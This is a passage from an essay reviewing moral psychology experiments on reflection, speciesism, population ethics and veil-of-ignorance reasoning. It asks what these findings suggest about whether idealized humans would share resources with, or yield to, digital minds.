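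*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. In all three, people who thought about reasons were more sensitive to norms than people who relied on intuition. They were also more sensitive to consequences, but only in the second experiment. In the third, another group thought about their intuitions and showed no similar increase in sensitivity to norms. The time people took also did not consistently explain the results, so what they thought about seems to have mattered more than how long they thought.

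This is a problem for the idea that respect for moral rules is just an emotional reflex. It also fits Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, in which people asked to reflect judged pushing or dropping the man more harshly. But greater sensitivity to norms doesn't necessarily mean greater partiality. People who thought about reasons were also more likely to support actions that prevented harm, and a duty to help those in need may be quite impartial. Ng and colleagues also didn't control which reasons people considered, so some may have thought mostly about rules and others mostly about results.

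The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin have objected to the CNI model's assumptions and dilemmas, and questioned whether its findings hold when the model is changed. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) defend the model in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*.

### Who is harmed and who benefits

Even if reflection made people more willing to push the man, they would not necessarily have become more impartial. In the usual dilemmas, the victim and the people saved are all strangers, so participants can choose to save more lives without giving up anything or anyone they care about. But Kahane and colleagues cite studies in which people's willingness to accept a sacrifice depended on whether it would save compatriots or foreigners, family or strangers, and humans or animals.

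Accepting instrumental harm could even be bad for digital minds. Someone who thinks the end justifies the means, but cares only about humans, might destroy a million happy digital minds to save five people. But an impartially benevolent person who rejects instrumental harm might give digital minds everything she owns and still refuse to take anything from other humans.

Answers to hypothetical dilemmas may also be a poor guide to what people would do. Capraro and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets in which participants believed they could give one mouse an electric shock to spare five others. Participants' answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict their choices in the experiment.

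Even impartial beneficence, as Kahane and colleagues measure it, differs somewhat from impartial welfarism. Three of their five statements are mainly about self-sacrifice, and one is about whether failing to help is as bad as doing harm. Only one is directly about treating strangers and people close to us alike, and it mentions "all human beings on the planet". Someone could agree completely with all five statements and still give digital minds none of the 100 units.

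## Deliberation, age and the priority given to humans over animals

Relying on reason barely changed impartial beneficence in Capraro and colleagues' experiments, but reflection might still change how people weigh humans against animals. Caviola and Capraro (2020) tested this in *Liking but Devaluing Animals*, using three main and two supplementary experiments with 3,288 participants in total.

As in those earlier experiments, participants first read a short passage that encouraged them to rely on either reason or emotion. In the first experiment, 660 Americans chose between saving a human and a very intelligent chimpanzee, or between saving a dog and a pig. In the second, 508 people said how they would divide $100 between two charities. In the third, 435 people compared humans or dogs with chimpanzees, elephants and pigs in several dilemmas. On the seven-point scales, 4 is neutral and 7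 is the strongest preference for the human or the dog.

| Preference | Relying on emotion | Relying on reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human over chimpanzee (1–7) | 5.97 | 6.42 |
| Dog over pig (1–7) | 6.15 | 5.23 |
| Charity for humans over one for animals | $55.20 | $72.86 |
| Charity for dogs over one for pigs | $74.36 | $63.31 |
| Human over three other species (1–7) | 5.70 | 6.17 |
| Dog over three other species (1–7) | 5.16 | 4.29 |

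People who relied on reason showed a stronger preference for humans over animals in all three experiments, by about a third of a standard deviation in the dilemmas and two-thirds in the charity task. But they showed a weaker preference for dogs over other animals, so relying on reason didn't make people more or less partial across the board.

### Liking and moral status

Caviola and Capraro think people who rely on emotion help the beings they like, while people who rely on reason help the beings they believe matter more morally. In the charity experiment, they also asked participants which beings they liked more and which should matter more "from a purely ethical perspective". On a scale where 4 means "equally", participants liked humans about as much as animals (4.11) but thought humans should matter more (5.25). They liked dogs much more than pigs (5.70) but thought dogs should matter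 only slightly more (4.48). If reason shifts people's attention from liking to moral status, it should make them favor humans more over animals and dogs less over pigs.

The donations fit this account. Among people relying on emotion, each extra point of liking was associated with about $11 more donated to the favored charity, and each extra point of moral status with about $4 more. Among people relying on reason, the figures were about $4 for liking and $9 for moral status.

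The third experiment supports the account better for dogs than for humans. Participants again liked dogs more than the other animals (5.45) but gave them almost the same moral status (4.06). But this time they favored humans over animals about as much in liking (5.45) as in moral status (5.61). A shift from liking to moral status should therefore have had little effect on their preference for humans, yet that preference was 0.47 points stronger under reason, a difference similar to the first experiment's. Participants also rated liking and status after making their choices, so some may have adjusted their opinions to match.

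### How much a short instruction can show

Reading one paragraph in favor of reason involves little reflection. Participants in these experiments did not read an argument about animals, hear an objection or come back to the question a week later. Caviola and Capraro also acknowledge that participants may have given the answers they thought sounded rational or emotional.

The supplementary experiments partly address this worry. When given no instruction, people who said they had thought deliberatively scored higher on a questionnaire about speciesism than people who said they had thought emotionally. The main experiments also had no neutral group, but a supplementary experiment that included one found that reason raised scores and emotion lowered them.

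Caviola and Capraro dropped participants who failed a check on whether they had followed the instruction, including 145 of 805 in the first experiment. Dropping people after random assignment can make the groups differ, because people who ignore an instruction to be emotional may differ from people who ignore an instruction to be rational. But if the instruction had no effect on those 145 people, and they were spread evenly across the groups, including them would only have reduced the difference for humans from 0.45 to about 0.37. In the third experiment, they dropped only 33 of 468 people and found a difference of the same size. The exclusions therefore probably don't explain the result.

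All five experiments come from the same two researchers, so evidence from other teams is valuable. Jaquet, Gouiran and Cova (2022), in *Utilitarianism and the Moral Status of Animals*, gave versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test and questionnaires about animals to two groups of Americans (427 and 234 people). On a speciesism scale that Caviola helped design, people who solved more of the puzzles were slightly more speciesist, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.18. On Jaquet's own scale, which compares human and animal interests more directly, the correlations were only about 0.1 and could have been due to chance. People who valued open-minded thinking were clearly less speciesist on the first scale in one group (−0.39) but not in the other (−0.01). These results weakly support the idea that reflective people favor humans more, and they depend heavily on how reflectiveness is measured.

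Applying one's moral beliefs also differs from revising them. Someone who believes that humans matter far more than chimpanzees will probably apply that belief more firmly after reading that she should be rational. Idealized humans would also ask whether the belief is true. Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, warns that forced-choice surveys tend to capture people's first intuitions, not the ones they would have after a long philosophical conversation, and that few people other than ethicists have thought explicitly about the principles involved. Caviola and Capraro suggest that moral arguments might reduce speciesism even though a bare instruction to deliberate increases it. In the university classes on eating meat, students who read an argument against it became more critical of factory farming, which gives this suggestion some support.

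### When mental capacities are equal

The effect of further reflection also depends on why people put humans first. If it is because humans can reason, plan and feel guilt, they should give the same priority to any being that can do these things, including a digital mind. But if people favor humans simply for being human, a being's mental capacities won't determine whether it gets the same priority.

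Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, separated the two explanations in six studies with 2,217 people. In one study, 250 participants read about cognitively impaired humans and chimpanzees with exactly the same mental capacities and the same ability to suffer. When both had the higher of two levels of capacity, 78% would give the only dose of a life-saving medicine to the human, 19% thought either choice was equally right and 3% would give it to the chimpanzee. Another 253 people considered a wider range, including humans and chimpanzees whom scientists had enhanced beyond the normal human level:

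| Whose capacities are higher | Save the human | Either is equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human's | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Neither's | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| The chimpanzee's | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

When the human had higher mental capacities than the chimpanzee, the average answer was 2.0 points from neutral on a seven-point scale. The distance shrank to 1.5 points when their capacities were equal and to 0.7 when the chimpanzee's were higher. By this measure, three-quarters of the priority given to the human remained when capacities were equal, and more than a third remained even when the difference was reversed.

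The scale records only how firmly people choose the human, not how much more they think a human is worth. Someone could answer "definitely the human" whether they think a human matters 1% more than an equally capable chimpanzee or a thousand times more. Some participants may also have had reasons that an impartial welfarist would accept, such as an assumption that the human would live longer or leave behind a grieving family. So the priority that remains may not all be speciesism.

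Several philosophers argue that impaired humans should have priority over animals because they belong to a species whose typical members can reason. To see whether ordinary people think this way, Caviola and colleagues invented an extraterrestrial species, the Atlans. Some of the 559 participants read that typical Atlans were as intelligent as humans, and others that they were about as intelligent as monkeys. In both versions, a few individuals differed from the rest of their species. The typical intelligence of the species made no significant difference. On average across several dilemmas, 55% of participants put humans ahead of Atlans when the species was intelligent, and 60% did when it was less intelligent.

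When monkeys took the place of the Atlans, 85% put humans first. In a later study, participants rated typical Atlans and monkeys as about equally intelligent and equally similar to humans, but still treated the monkeys worse. The clearest difference was that they thought of monkeys as animals. Caviola and colleagues suspect a specific bias against animals, but they consider the evidence tentative, partly because people may find a brilliant monkey harder to imagine than a brilliant alien. If the bias is real, results about animals may understate how much weight people would give to digital minds, although people could have other prejudices against machines.

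### Favoring one's own species or ranking humans higher

Two beliefs could lead a person to save a human instead of an equally capable alien. One, which Caviola and colleagues call species-relativism, is that every individual should favor its own species, much as parents everywhere may favor their own children. The other, species-absolutism, is that humans are worth more no matter who is choosing, so even an alien should save the human.

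To tell these beliefs apart, the researchers varied the rescuer's species. In one study, 394 people read about humans and chimpanzees of similar ability who were trapped without food, and about a single rescuer who could feed only one group. When the rescuer was human, 79% thought the rescuer should feed the humans. When the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60% thought it should feed the chimpanzees. The two figures would be about the same if everyone were a relativist, and the second would be only about 21% if everyone were an absolutist. The result is closer to relativism, but the 19-point gap suggests that some people also rank humans higher.

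Absolutism was weaker when all the beings were as intelligent as ordinary humans. Among 214 participants, 56% thought a human rescuer should save a human before an Atlan. When the rescuer was an Atlan, 40% thought it should save the Atlan first and 14% the human. When an Atlan had to choose between a human and a member of a third species, the Bredlans, 72% thought it should flip a coin, 18% favored the human and 10% the Bredlan. Religious people were no more likely than others to rank humans higher.

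The difference matters for the prediction about idealized humans. A species-relativist can agree that a digital mind's happiness is as valuable as a human's, and that digital minds may favor one another, but she rejects the demand that she be impartial herself. She might therefore divide the 100 units of resources fairly evenly with digital minds, or support a treaty that gives each side a share, but she would have no reason to accept humanity's extinction for the sake of greater total welfare. An absolutist would think that moving resources away from humans makes the outcome worse unless others gain enough to make up for it.

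Reflection may weaken absolutism more easily than relativism. Caviola and colleagues suggest that absolutism may be largely implicit, and that most people might not endorse it if someone spelled it out. Relativism resembles loyalty to family and country, which many people defend after thinking about it. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined intelligent but disgusting aliens who threaten to exterminate humanity, and thought that a call to stand up for human beings would be perfectly intelligible as an ethical appeal. Hopster answers that the existence of such loyalty doesn't show that it is justified.

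A similar dispute divides Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan. Singer holds that similar interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. Kagan has suggested, without fully endorsing the idea, that it might matter morally whether a pain belongs to a human. Kagan argues that Singer also relies on an intuition in drawing the line between beings that can feel and things that can't. Hopster sides with Singer, on the grounds that fairness supports equal weight and that beliefs that serve the believer's own interests deserve extra suspicion. All of these philosophers had thought about the question for far longer than any survey participant, yet they disagreed.

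### Children and adults

If favoring humans is a belief that people reach by thinking, children should hold it less firmly than adults. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, found a large difference in this direction. They showed 207 children aged 5 to 9 and 222 American adults two sinking boats, one carrying people and the other carrying dogs or pigs. Participants could save only one boat, or say that they couldn't decide. Of the children, 71% saved 100 dogs over one person, and most saved 10 pigs over one person. Nearly all the adults saved the person, even over 100 dogs or pigs.

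Suppose the person has 50 years left to live and each of the 100 dogs has six. Saving the dogs would then preserve 600 years of life, so an adult who chooses the person and cares only about years of life, weighted by species, must value one human year more than 12 dog years. Someone who thinks humans get much more welfare from each year might accept this without being speciesist. But children's ratings of how intelligent humans and animals are, and how much they can suffer, were similar to adults' ratings, so beliefs about human and animal minds don't seem to explain why the age groups chose differently.

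A second study, with 61 children and 64 adults, tested whether children were just saving the animals they liked. Participants said which boat "Mr. X", a character who always does the right thing, would save. The children again gave humans less priority than the adults did. Paruzel-Czachura (2024) extended the finding to monkeys and to participants in Poland.

Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, then tested whether adults give humans more priority than children do because they care more about species or about intelligence. They told adults and children aged 6 to 10, 122 participants in the United States and 185 in Spain, about a magical snowfall that had made some people and monkeys very smart and others much less smart, without changing how much they could feel. In both countries, children were less likely than adults to put humans first, whether the monkey was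 less smart than the person, equally smart or smarter, though the American gap was not statistically significant when the choice was between a less smart person and a really smart monkey. American adults also tended to save the smarter of two people or two monkeys, while American children showed no reliable preference. So adults seem to give more weight than children to species, and perhaps to intelligence as well.

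The change seems to continue through childhood. In research that Caviola and colleagues review, 5-year-olds placed more animals at the center of their moral concern, while 10-year-olds placed more humans there and animals nearer the edge. In several studies by Luke McGuire and colleagues, also cited in the review, children were less likely than adults to classify farmed animals as food and showed more moral concern about eating them. Adolescents tended to give animals especially low moral standing.

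### Growing up as reflection or as absorbing a norm

These results could be further evidence that reflection favors humans, since adults have had more time to think than children. Adults also know more about what a human life contains, such as decades-long plans and people who depend on one another. A 6-year-old who saves the dogs may not have considered that the person could have children.

Wilks and colleagues instead suggest that the belief in humans' special importance is "a socially acquired ideology", which may develop as children see the many ways people use animals. A child eats chicken for years before anyone asks her to justify it, so by the time she thinks about the question, she has a motive to conclude that eating chicken is acceptable. Psychologists have found that people think animals they classify as food are less able to suffer than pets, which suggests that some thinking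 about animals serves to excuse eating them. If so, more years of thinking need not bring people closer to what they would believe with full information.

Relying on emotion also doesn't make adults' judgments much like children's. In Caviola and Capraro's first experiment, adults who relied on emotion still strongly favored a human over a very intelligent chimpanzee, averaging almost 6 out of 7. The comparison is rough because the children faced different animals and larger numbers, but thinking style probably explains only a small part of the gap between children and adults.

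Wilks and colleagues expect strong speciesism to be less common where more people are vegetarian and where adolescents have more friendly contact with animals, according to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. A good test would compare societies that differ in these ways. The comparison between the United States and Spain can't test this well, since most people in both countries eat meat. A stronger design would follow the same children for years and record what their families eat, what they learn about animals and how their answers change.

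Such a design would also help to separate age from schooling. Older children have usually had more schooling, so comparing age groups can't show whether the change comes from lessons, friends, family meals or independent thought. Lessons can also have opposite effects. One that presents cows as a source of milk may teach children to see animals as resources, while the university classes on eating meat moved students the other way. Researchers could therefore learn little about reflection from even a clear link between education and speciesism unless they knew what the students had been taught.

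If idealized humans gave up a norm they had absorbed, they wouldn't necessarily return to what children believe. The children in these studies valued dogs more than pigs, which is hard to justify by the animals' capacity for welfare. But they let large numbers of animals outweigh one person, which most adults refused to do. In that respect, the children's choices were closer to impartial welfarism than the adults'.

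### Sacrificing a few animals to save many

Robert Nozick discussed the idea that people should add up welfare when dealing with animals but not with humans, under the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, a farmer may kill one cow to save five others but may not kill one person to save five people.

In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues used ten studies with 4,662 participants to examine how closely ordinary moral judgment matches the slogan in the title. In the first study, 905 Americans read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals of some species unless 10 healthy individuals of the same species were infected to find a vaccine. Participants rated infecting the 10 from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right), and could also say that it would never be right, however many it saved.

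| Species | Average rating | Never right |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% |

People were much more willing to sacrifice animals than humans, but few made decisions about animals purely by adding up harms and benefits. Between a quarter and two-fifths would never allow the sacrifice of the animals they read about. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people apply the same kind of constraint to humans and animals, but that it weakens as they value the victim less. Beliefs about intelligence and the capacity to suffer explain part of the difference. However, people were more willing to sacrifice animals even when the researchers described them as more intelligent and more capable of suffering than some humans.

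This complicates the prediction, because its first two steps may work against each other. Participants were most willing to sacrifice some lives to save others when they placed little value on those lives. In the first study, less speciesist participants were more averse to harming the animals, with a correlation of −0.48 between speciesism and aversion to harm. So a person who comes to care more about pigs may conclude that nobody should sacrifice a pig for the greater good, just as nobody should sacrifice a person, rather than start adding up pigs' welfare alongside that of humans. If concern for digital minds grew in the same way, people might grant these minds rights against harm without agreeing to sacrifice humans for them.

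### Utilitarian judgments and the status of animals

Utilitarianism and concern for animals have been linked in philosophy since Bentham. But an earlier French study found that people who said they would push the man off the footbridge had more hostile attitudes toward animals. Jaquet and colleagues thought the study had measured both utilitarianism and attitudes toward animals poorly, because it asked participants what they would do instead of what would be right, and used only two statements about animals.

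In their first study, Jaquet and colleagues gave 427 people ten pairs of dilemmas of the kind used in process dissociation. In one case where the harm does no good, a driver swerves into a group of schoolchildren to avoid a mother and her baby. People who more often accepted harm that prevented greater harm had a lower opinion of animals, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.39 across three questionnaires. But many of them also accepted harm that did no good. When the researchers removed everyone who had accepted more than three of these pointless harms, the correlations among the remaining 269 people fell to between 0.00 and 0.16. Most of the apparent hostility of "utilitarians" toward animals seems to come from people who are less bothered by harm in general. But the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Participants also accepted a third of the supposedly pointless harms on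 average, so some of the cases may have been less clear than intended.

The second study covered more of utilitarian ethics. Its 234 participants judged sacrifices, harmless but disgusting acts, the difference between killing and letting die, the purpose of punishment, and how much people must give up for strangers. In one story, a woman throws away a letter asking for $100 to vaccinate thirty children. This time, willingness to sacrifice people was not linked to attitudes toward animals. Participants more tolerant of harmless but disgusting acts, as a utilitarian would be, were somewhat more speciesist on two of the three questionnaires.

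The questions about giving things up for strangers come closest to impartial beneficence. As a utilitarian philosopher would expect, people who condemned the woman and others like her more harshly tended to give animals more weight. But the strongest of the three correlations was only 0.14 in size, so it accounts for about 2% of the differences between people, and the other two could have been due to chance.

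Most of these participants had probably never studied utilitarianism. A person can feel strongly that the rich should help the poor without noticing that the same reasoning applies to pigs. Idealized humans would notice, and would have to either extend the principle to pigs or limit it to people. Training in philosophy might link utilitarian judgments more closely to concern for animals, as it may link instrumental harm to impartial beneficence, but a closer link would not by itself make people more impartial.

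## Choosing for whole populations

Researchers can test whether people add up welfare, the second step in the prediction about idealized humans, by asking them to compare whole populations. These studies produced the evidence most favorable to the prediction. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) ran nine experiments with 5,776 Americans recruited online. In two of the experiments, asking people to reflect moved them toward favoring greater total welfare.

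### Total against average

Totalists rank populations by the sum of everyone's welfare, as impartial welfarists do. Averagists rank them by welfare per person, so they prefer a few extremely happy people to a huge population that is slightly less happy. Most participants seemed to care about both total and average welfare. When two happy civilizations differed only in size, participants leaned slightly toward the larger one. But when two civilizations had the same total welfare, such as 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 people at +40 on a scale from −100 to +100, participants clearly preferred the one with the higher average.

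Of the 825 people who made this second kind of choice, only 47% recognized that the totals were equal, and about three in ten could calculate a total when asked. Those who answered all these questions correctly still preferred the higher average, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the preference.

Another experiment tested cases where the two principles conflict. Some participants compared a civilization of 1,000 people at +100 with a larger one that had a lower average but a higher total. Others compared unhappy civilizations, with the same levels below zero instead of above it. The researchers told half of the participants to "respond quickly" and follow "your first gut reaction". They told the other half to "think long and hard about the answer", adding that they might or might not end up agreeing with their first reaction. In the table, 4 means the two civilizations are equally good,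 scores above 4 indicate a preference for the better total, and scores below 4 indicate a preference for the better average.

| Larger civilization | Happy: intuition | Happy: reflection | Unhappy: intuition | Unhappy: reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at ±90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 people at ±70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 people at ±50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
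| 1 million people at ±50 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion people at ±50 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

Reflection raised all of these averages. The overall effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, and thinking style accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers. But reflection did not make the typical participant a totalist. The average rose from about 3.4 to 3.9 across the five happy choices and from about 3.7 to 4.0 across the unhappy ones, so people who reflected ended up close to neutral. Even after reflecting, they leaned toward 1,000 people at +100 over a billion at +50, although the billion have 500,000 times as much total welfare.

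The sample shrank from 622 to 461, mainly because 159 people misunderstood level 0, most of them taking it to mean extreme unhappiness. The pattern was the same with everyone included. A more serious problem is that the study had no neutral group, so hurrying may have pushed people toward the average instead of reflection pushing them toward the total. Caviola and colleagues also suggest that people may focus on the average when it is easier to see. Here the average was printed on the screen, while finding the total required multiplication. They think intuition might favor the total if that were the easier number to read off, and they warn against concluding that reflection always favors totalism. Idealized humans could do the multiplication without deciding that the total is what matters.

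### A better average and more suffering

Averagism implies that adding people whose lives are worse than nothing can make a population better, which most philosophers reject. Suppose 1,000 people live at a welfare level of −10, and 1,000 more come into existence at −5. The average rises from −10 to −7.5, even though all 2,000 people have lives that are worse than nothing.

| Population | Average | Total |
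|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at −10 | −10 | −10,000 |
| The same people and 1,000 at −5 | −7.5 | −15,000 |

The second population has higher average welfare, even though nobody is better off and there is more suffering. A totalist would call it worse, while an averagist would have to call it better.

Another experiment, with 482 people, used more extreme numbers. One civilization had 1,000 people at −100, which the researchers described as the worst suffering imaginable. The other had the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 at −10, −50 or −90. On average, participants preferred the larger civilization in all three cases. When the additional people were at −90, average welfare rose only from −100 to −95, while total welfare fell from −100,000 to −190,000.

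The same reflection prompts again had an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. For happy populations, the average answer moved from 3.3 to 3.9 on the scale where 4 is neutral. For unhappy ones, it moved from 2.7 to 3.0, a change that on its own could be due to chance. Even people who had just thought "long and hard" mostly preferred the outcome with more suffering.

The participants probably didn't believe in averagism as a principle. When the researchers asked in general terms about creating unhappy people who are less unhappy than the current average, participants called it bad. More than a third of those who judged the unhappy civilizations gave a totalist answer to this general question and averagist answers to the concrete ones. Perhaps they compared the two civilizations as wholes and didn't notice that one was the other with more misery added. Someone who asks which of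 the two she would rather live in will also favor the better average. An idealized person who noticed the conflict would have to give up one of the answers, and the concrete one seems easier to give up. This is a better reason to expect movement toward totalism than the small effect of the prompts.

Moving away from averagism would not necessarily be bad for humans, though. If 1,000 humans with welfare of +50 each lived alongside 1,000 digital minds with +100 each, removing the humans would raise average welfare from 75 to 100 but lower total welfare from 150,000 to 100,000. An averagist would have a reason to want humanity gone even if humans used no resources that anyone else needed. A totalist would have such a reason only if the resources humans use could produce more welfare elsewhere.

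### Is it good to create happy people?

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that people favor "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". This principle would let people decline to create super-beneficiaries, but most participants did not seem to accept it. In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad. On a scale where 4 means a change makes no difference, they gave 5.1 to adding one extremely happy person and 3.1 to adding one extremely unhappy person.

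A second experiment, with 369 people, gave similar results:

| World before the change | Adding a happy person | Adding an unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

In an otherwise empty world, there are no parents or neighbors who might benefit from a new person. People still thought that creating a happy person there was good, and about as good as creating an unhappy person was bad.

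This removes one objection to the prediction, at least for these participants, but approving of one more happy person does not mean wanting as many as possible. Between happy civilizations of 1,000 and 10,000 people, participants preferred the larger (5.1), but between 1 billion and 10 billion, they slightly preferred the smaller (3.7). Their median ideal size for a happy civilization was 1.5 million. The researchers had told participants that there would be no overcrowding or shortage of resources and excluded those who didn't accept this, but several people still mentioned crowding in their comments. Under these conditions, a totalist would want the population to be as large as possible, which could be very large if digital minds are easy to copy.

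Participants also departed from a simple sum by giving suffering more weight than happiness. In an experiment, 278 people considered worlds whose happy and unhappy inhabitants felt equally intense emotions. On average, participants still required about 62% of inhabitants to be happy before they thought the world was better than no world, though 37% of participants thought 50% or 51% was enough. People were more demanding when they had to act. In a pilot study, 172 people considered pushing a button to create a world in which 10 people generally suffer. The median participant would push it only if the world also had at least 1,000 generally happy people. Someone who thinks this way might refuse to create a very happy digital civilization if a small share of its members would suffer.

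Participants in these experiments compared imaginary civilizations with ample resources, and no one had to give anything up. The experiments support the step of summing welfare, but they don't test whether people would accept human loss, because no one compared a human population with a digital one that would replace it.

### Behind the veil of ignorance

The veil of ignorance comes closer to testing sacrifice, because it asks people to choose without knowing whether they would gain or lose. Rawls used it to work out what a just society would be like. According to Kariv and Zame's *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance* (2008), he and the economist John Harsanyi shared the ideal that fair-minded people should choose for society as if they did not know their own place in it. But Rawls thought people choosing this way would protect whoever ended up worst off, while Harsanyi thought they would maximize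 average welfare.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, turned the idea into a two-stage exercise and tested it in seven experiments with 6,261 people. In the footbridge version, participants first imagined having an equal chance of being any of the six people involved, which gave them a 5 in 6 chance of living if someone pushed the man and a 1 in 6 chance if nobody did. They said what they would want for purely selfish reasons. Then they judged the ordinary footbridge case, with no uncertainty about who they were. More of them approved of pushing than in a control group that judged only the ordinary case.

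The exercise had similar effects on three other dilemmas:

- In a hospital, a decision-maker can take one patient off oxygen to save nine others, according to a description by the careers website The Ladders.
- A self-driving car can hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger.
- A donor can give $200 to a charity that would cure two people of blindness in India, or to one that would cure one person in the United States. As Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) explains, participants first imagined a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians and a one-in-three chance of being the American.

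The charity decision involved real money and bears most directly on impartial beneficence, because participants had to disregard nationality. The hospital and footbridge cases measure acceptance of instrumental harm, which reflection can increase without making people more impartial.

To check that impartiality was responsible, Huang and colleagues gave 735 people the self-driving car case and reversed the odds for some of them. These people imagined a 9 in 10 chance of being the lone passenger, which required just as much arithmetic but did not treat everyone equally. Afterward, they were less likely to approve of saving the pedestrians than people who had imagined the correct odds. This control doesn't fully isolate impartiality, because the reversed odds gave most people a selfish reason to protect the passenger, and they may have wanted their second answer to match their first. Huang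 and colleagues argue, based on other controls, that anchoring can't explain the effect, but philosophers' answers to trolley cases shift to match ones they have just given, so some of the change may come from a wish to be consistent.

Members of the same team repeated the exercise during a peak of the COVID-19 pandemic, using a case in which a doctor has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old arrived first and is already being prepared for it, and a 25-year-old arrived moments later. Whoever receives it will live to 80, so giving it to the younger patient saves 55 years of life instead of 15. In the first of two preregistered experiments, with 414 people, 66% of those who had done the veil exercise thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 53% of the controls. In the second, with 1,256 people, the figures were 61% and 53%.

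More people failed the comprehension questions in the veil groups, so excluding them could have left those groups with unusually careful thinkers. But the difference in the second experiment was still 8 percentage points when the researchers included everyone. The exercise had its largest effect on people with something at stake. Among the participants aged 60 or over, of whom there were only 110, approval was 33% in the control group and 62% after the exercise. So the veil can weaken people's bias toward themselves, which is part of what people hope reflection will do.

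The effect had limits. In the second experiment, 77% of people behind the veil wanted the doctor to save the younger patient, but only 61% of the same group then called this acceptable in the real case. Some evidently thought that what they would want for selfish reasons behind a veil did not settle what was right.

### When the veil favors the worst-off

Other veil experiments have led people away from maximizing. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, 2,508 people across five studies chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. One principle was to maximize the group's total, and another was to help whoever was worst off. People who didn't know their own position more often chose to help the worst-off than people who did, and they mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice. Their attitudes to risk did not adequately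 explain the result.

PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) adds that people who chose behind the veil were more likely to stand by their choice later. This is some evidence that the result reflects considered views. However, the preference persisted when participants knew that the other group members were bots. Concern for fairness toward other people can't explain that, so some participants may have been insuring themselves against a bad position or applying a familiar rule.

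A study without a veil points in a similar direction. In PNAS Nexus' *What guides moral decision-making*, 52 volunteers at a South Korean university allocated harm in a dilemma where reducing the total harm conflicted with helping the worst-off person. They tended to favor the worst-off person.

These results probably differ from Huang and colleagues' because the choices were different. In the footbridge case, someone dies whichever option people choose, so a selfish person behind the veil can only improve their odds of surviving. When everyone survives but some receive more than others, people can choose to protect the worst-off instead. Dividing resources between humans and digital minds could resemble either case, depending on whether humans would get less or get nothing.

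### A guaranteed floor

In experiments that began in the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked small groups, usually of five students, to discuss several principles for distributing income and try to agree unanimously on one. The students knew that the principle would affect their pay, but not which income class they would be in. Very few groups chose Rawls's principle of making the lowest income as high as possible, and only a minority chose to maximize average income with no conditions. Most chose to maximize the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum.

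These groups came closer to real deliberation than survey respondents do, because they had to answer one another's objections and live with the result. The philosopher Gillian Brock takes their choice as support for the view that people mainly want everyone to have enough. But their choice doesn't show that they rejected maximizing total welfare. An extra $1,000 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so someone who wanted to maximize welfare might also guarantee a minimum income. The groups were also making decisions about money, and their own members might have ended up poor.

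For humans sharing with super-beneficiaries, a floor would work like the reserve of 1 or 10 units in the earlier example. If idealized humans reasoned like most of these groups, their reasoning would match much of the prediction but stop before its last step.

A lot would depend on what the floor guaranteed and to whom. Suppose it guaranteed one unit of resources to every being. Ten humans and 90 digital minds would use up all 100 units, leaving none to raise the average, and there would not be enough for one more mind. If the floor instead guaranteed one unit of welfare, a human would need one unit of resources to reach it, but a digital mind would need only a fiftieth of a unit. The same resources could then support ten humans and as many as 4,500 digital minds. The students never faced this problem, because they could not create more people entitled to the minimum in their experiments.

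### Who stands behind the veil

Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings support consequentialist ethics. Nobody told participants to apply their first answer to the real dilemma, and anyone who thought the veil irrelevant could have ignored it. So if 8 to 13 more people in every hundred approve of the impartial option after the exercise, at least some people may find impartiality persuasive once they have tried it.

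But the exercise also builds in the impartiality that it is supposed to reveal. A mother can imagine being someone else's child and still believe she should save her own child first. If she has to choose without knowing which child is hers, she loses the fact she considers most important. Someone who thinks that each species may favor its own members could object in the same way to a veil that hides whether she is human. An idealized person would also have to reflect on whether to step behind the veil at all.

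The experimenter also decides who else is behind the veil. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that people in Rawls's version know only what is relevant to their roles as "free and equal moral persons". Whether a digital mind is such a person is one of the questions the argument about digital minds is supposed to settle. If only humans are behind the veil, a selfish chooser will give all 100 units to humans. If she has an equal chance of being a human or a digital mind, giving everything to the digital mind offers her an expected 2,500 units of welfare, compared with 50 if everything goes to the human. A cautious chooser might still set some units aside for humans, but the risk of being human would worry her less if digital minds outnumbered humans by 999 to 1.

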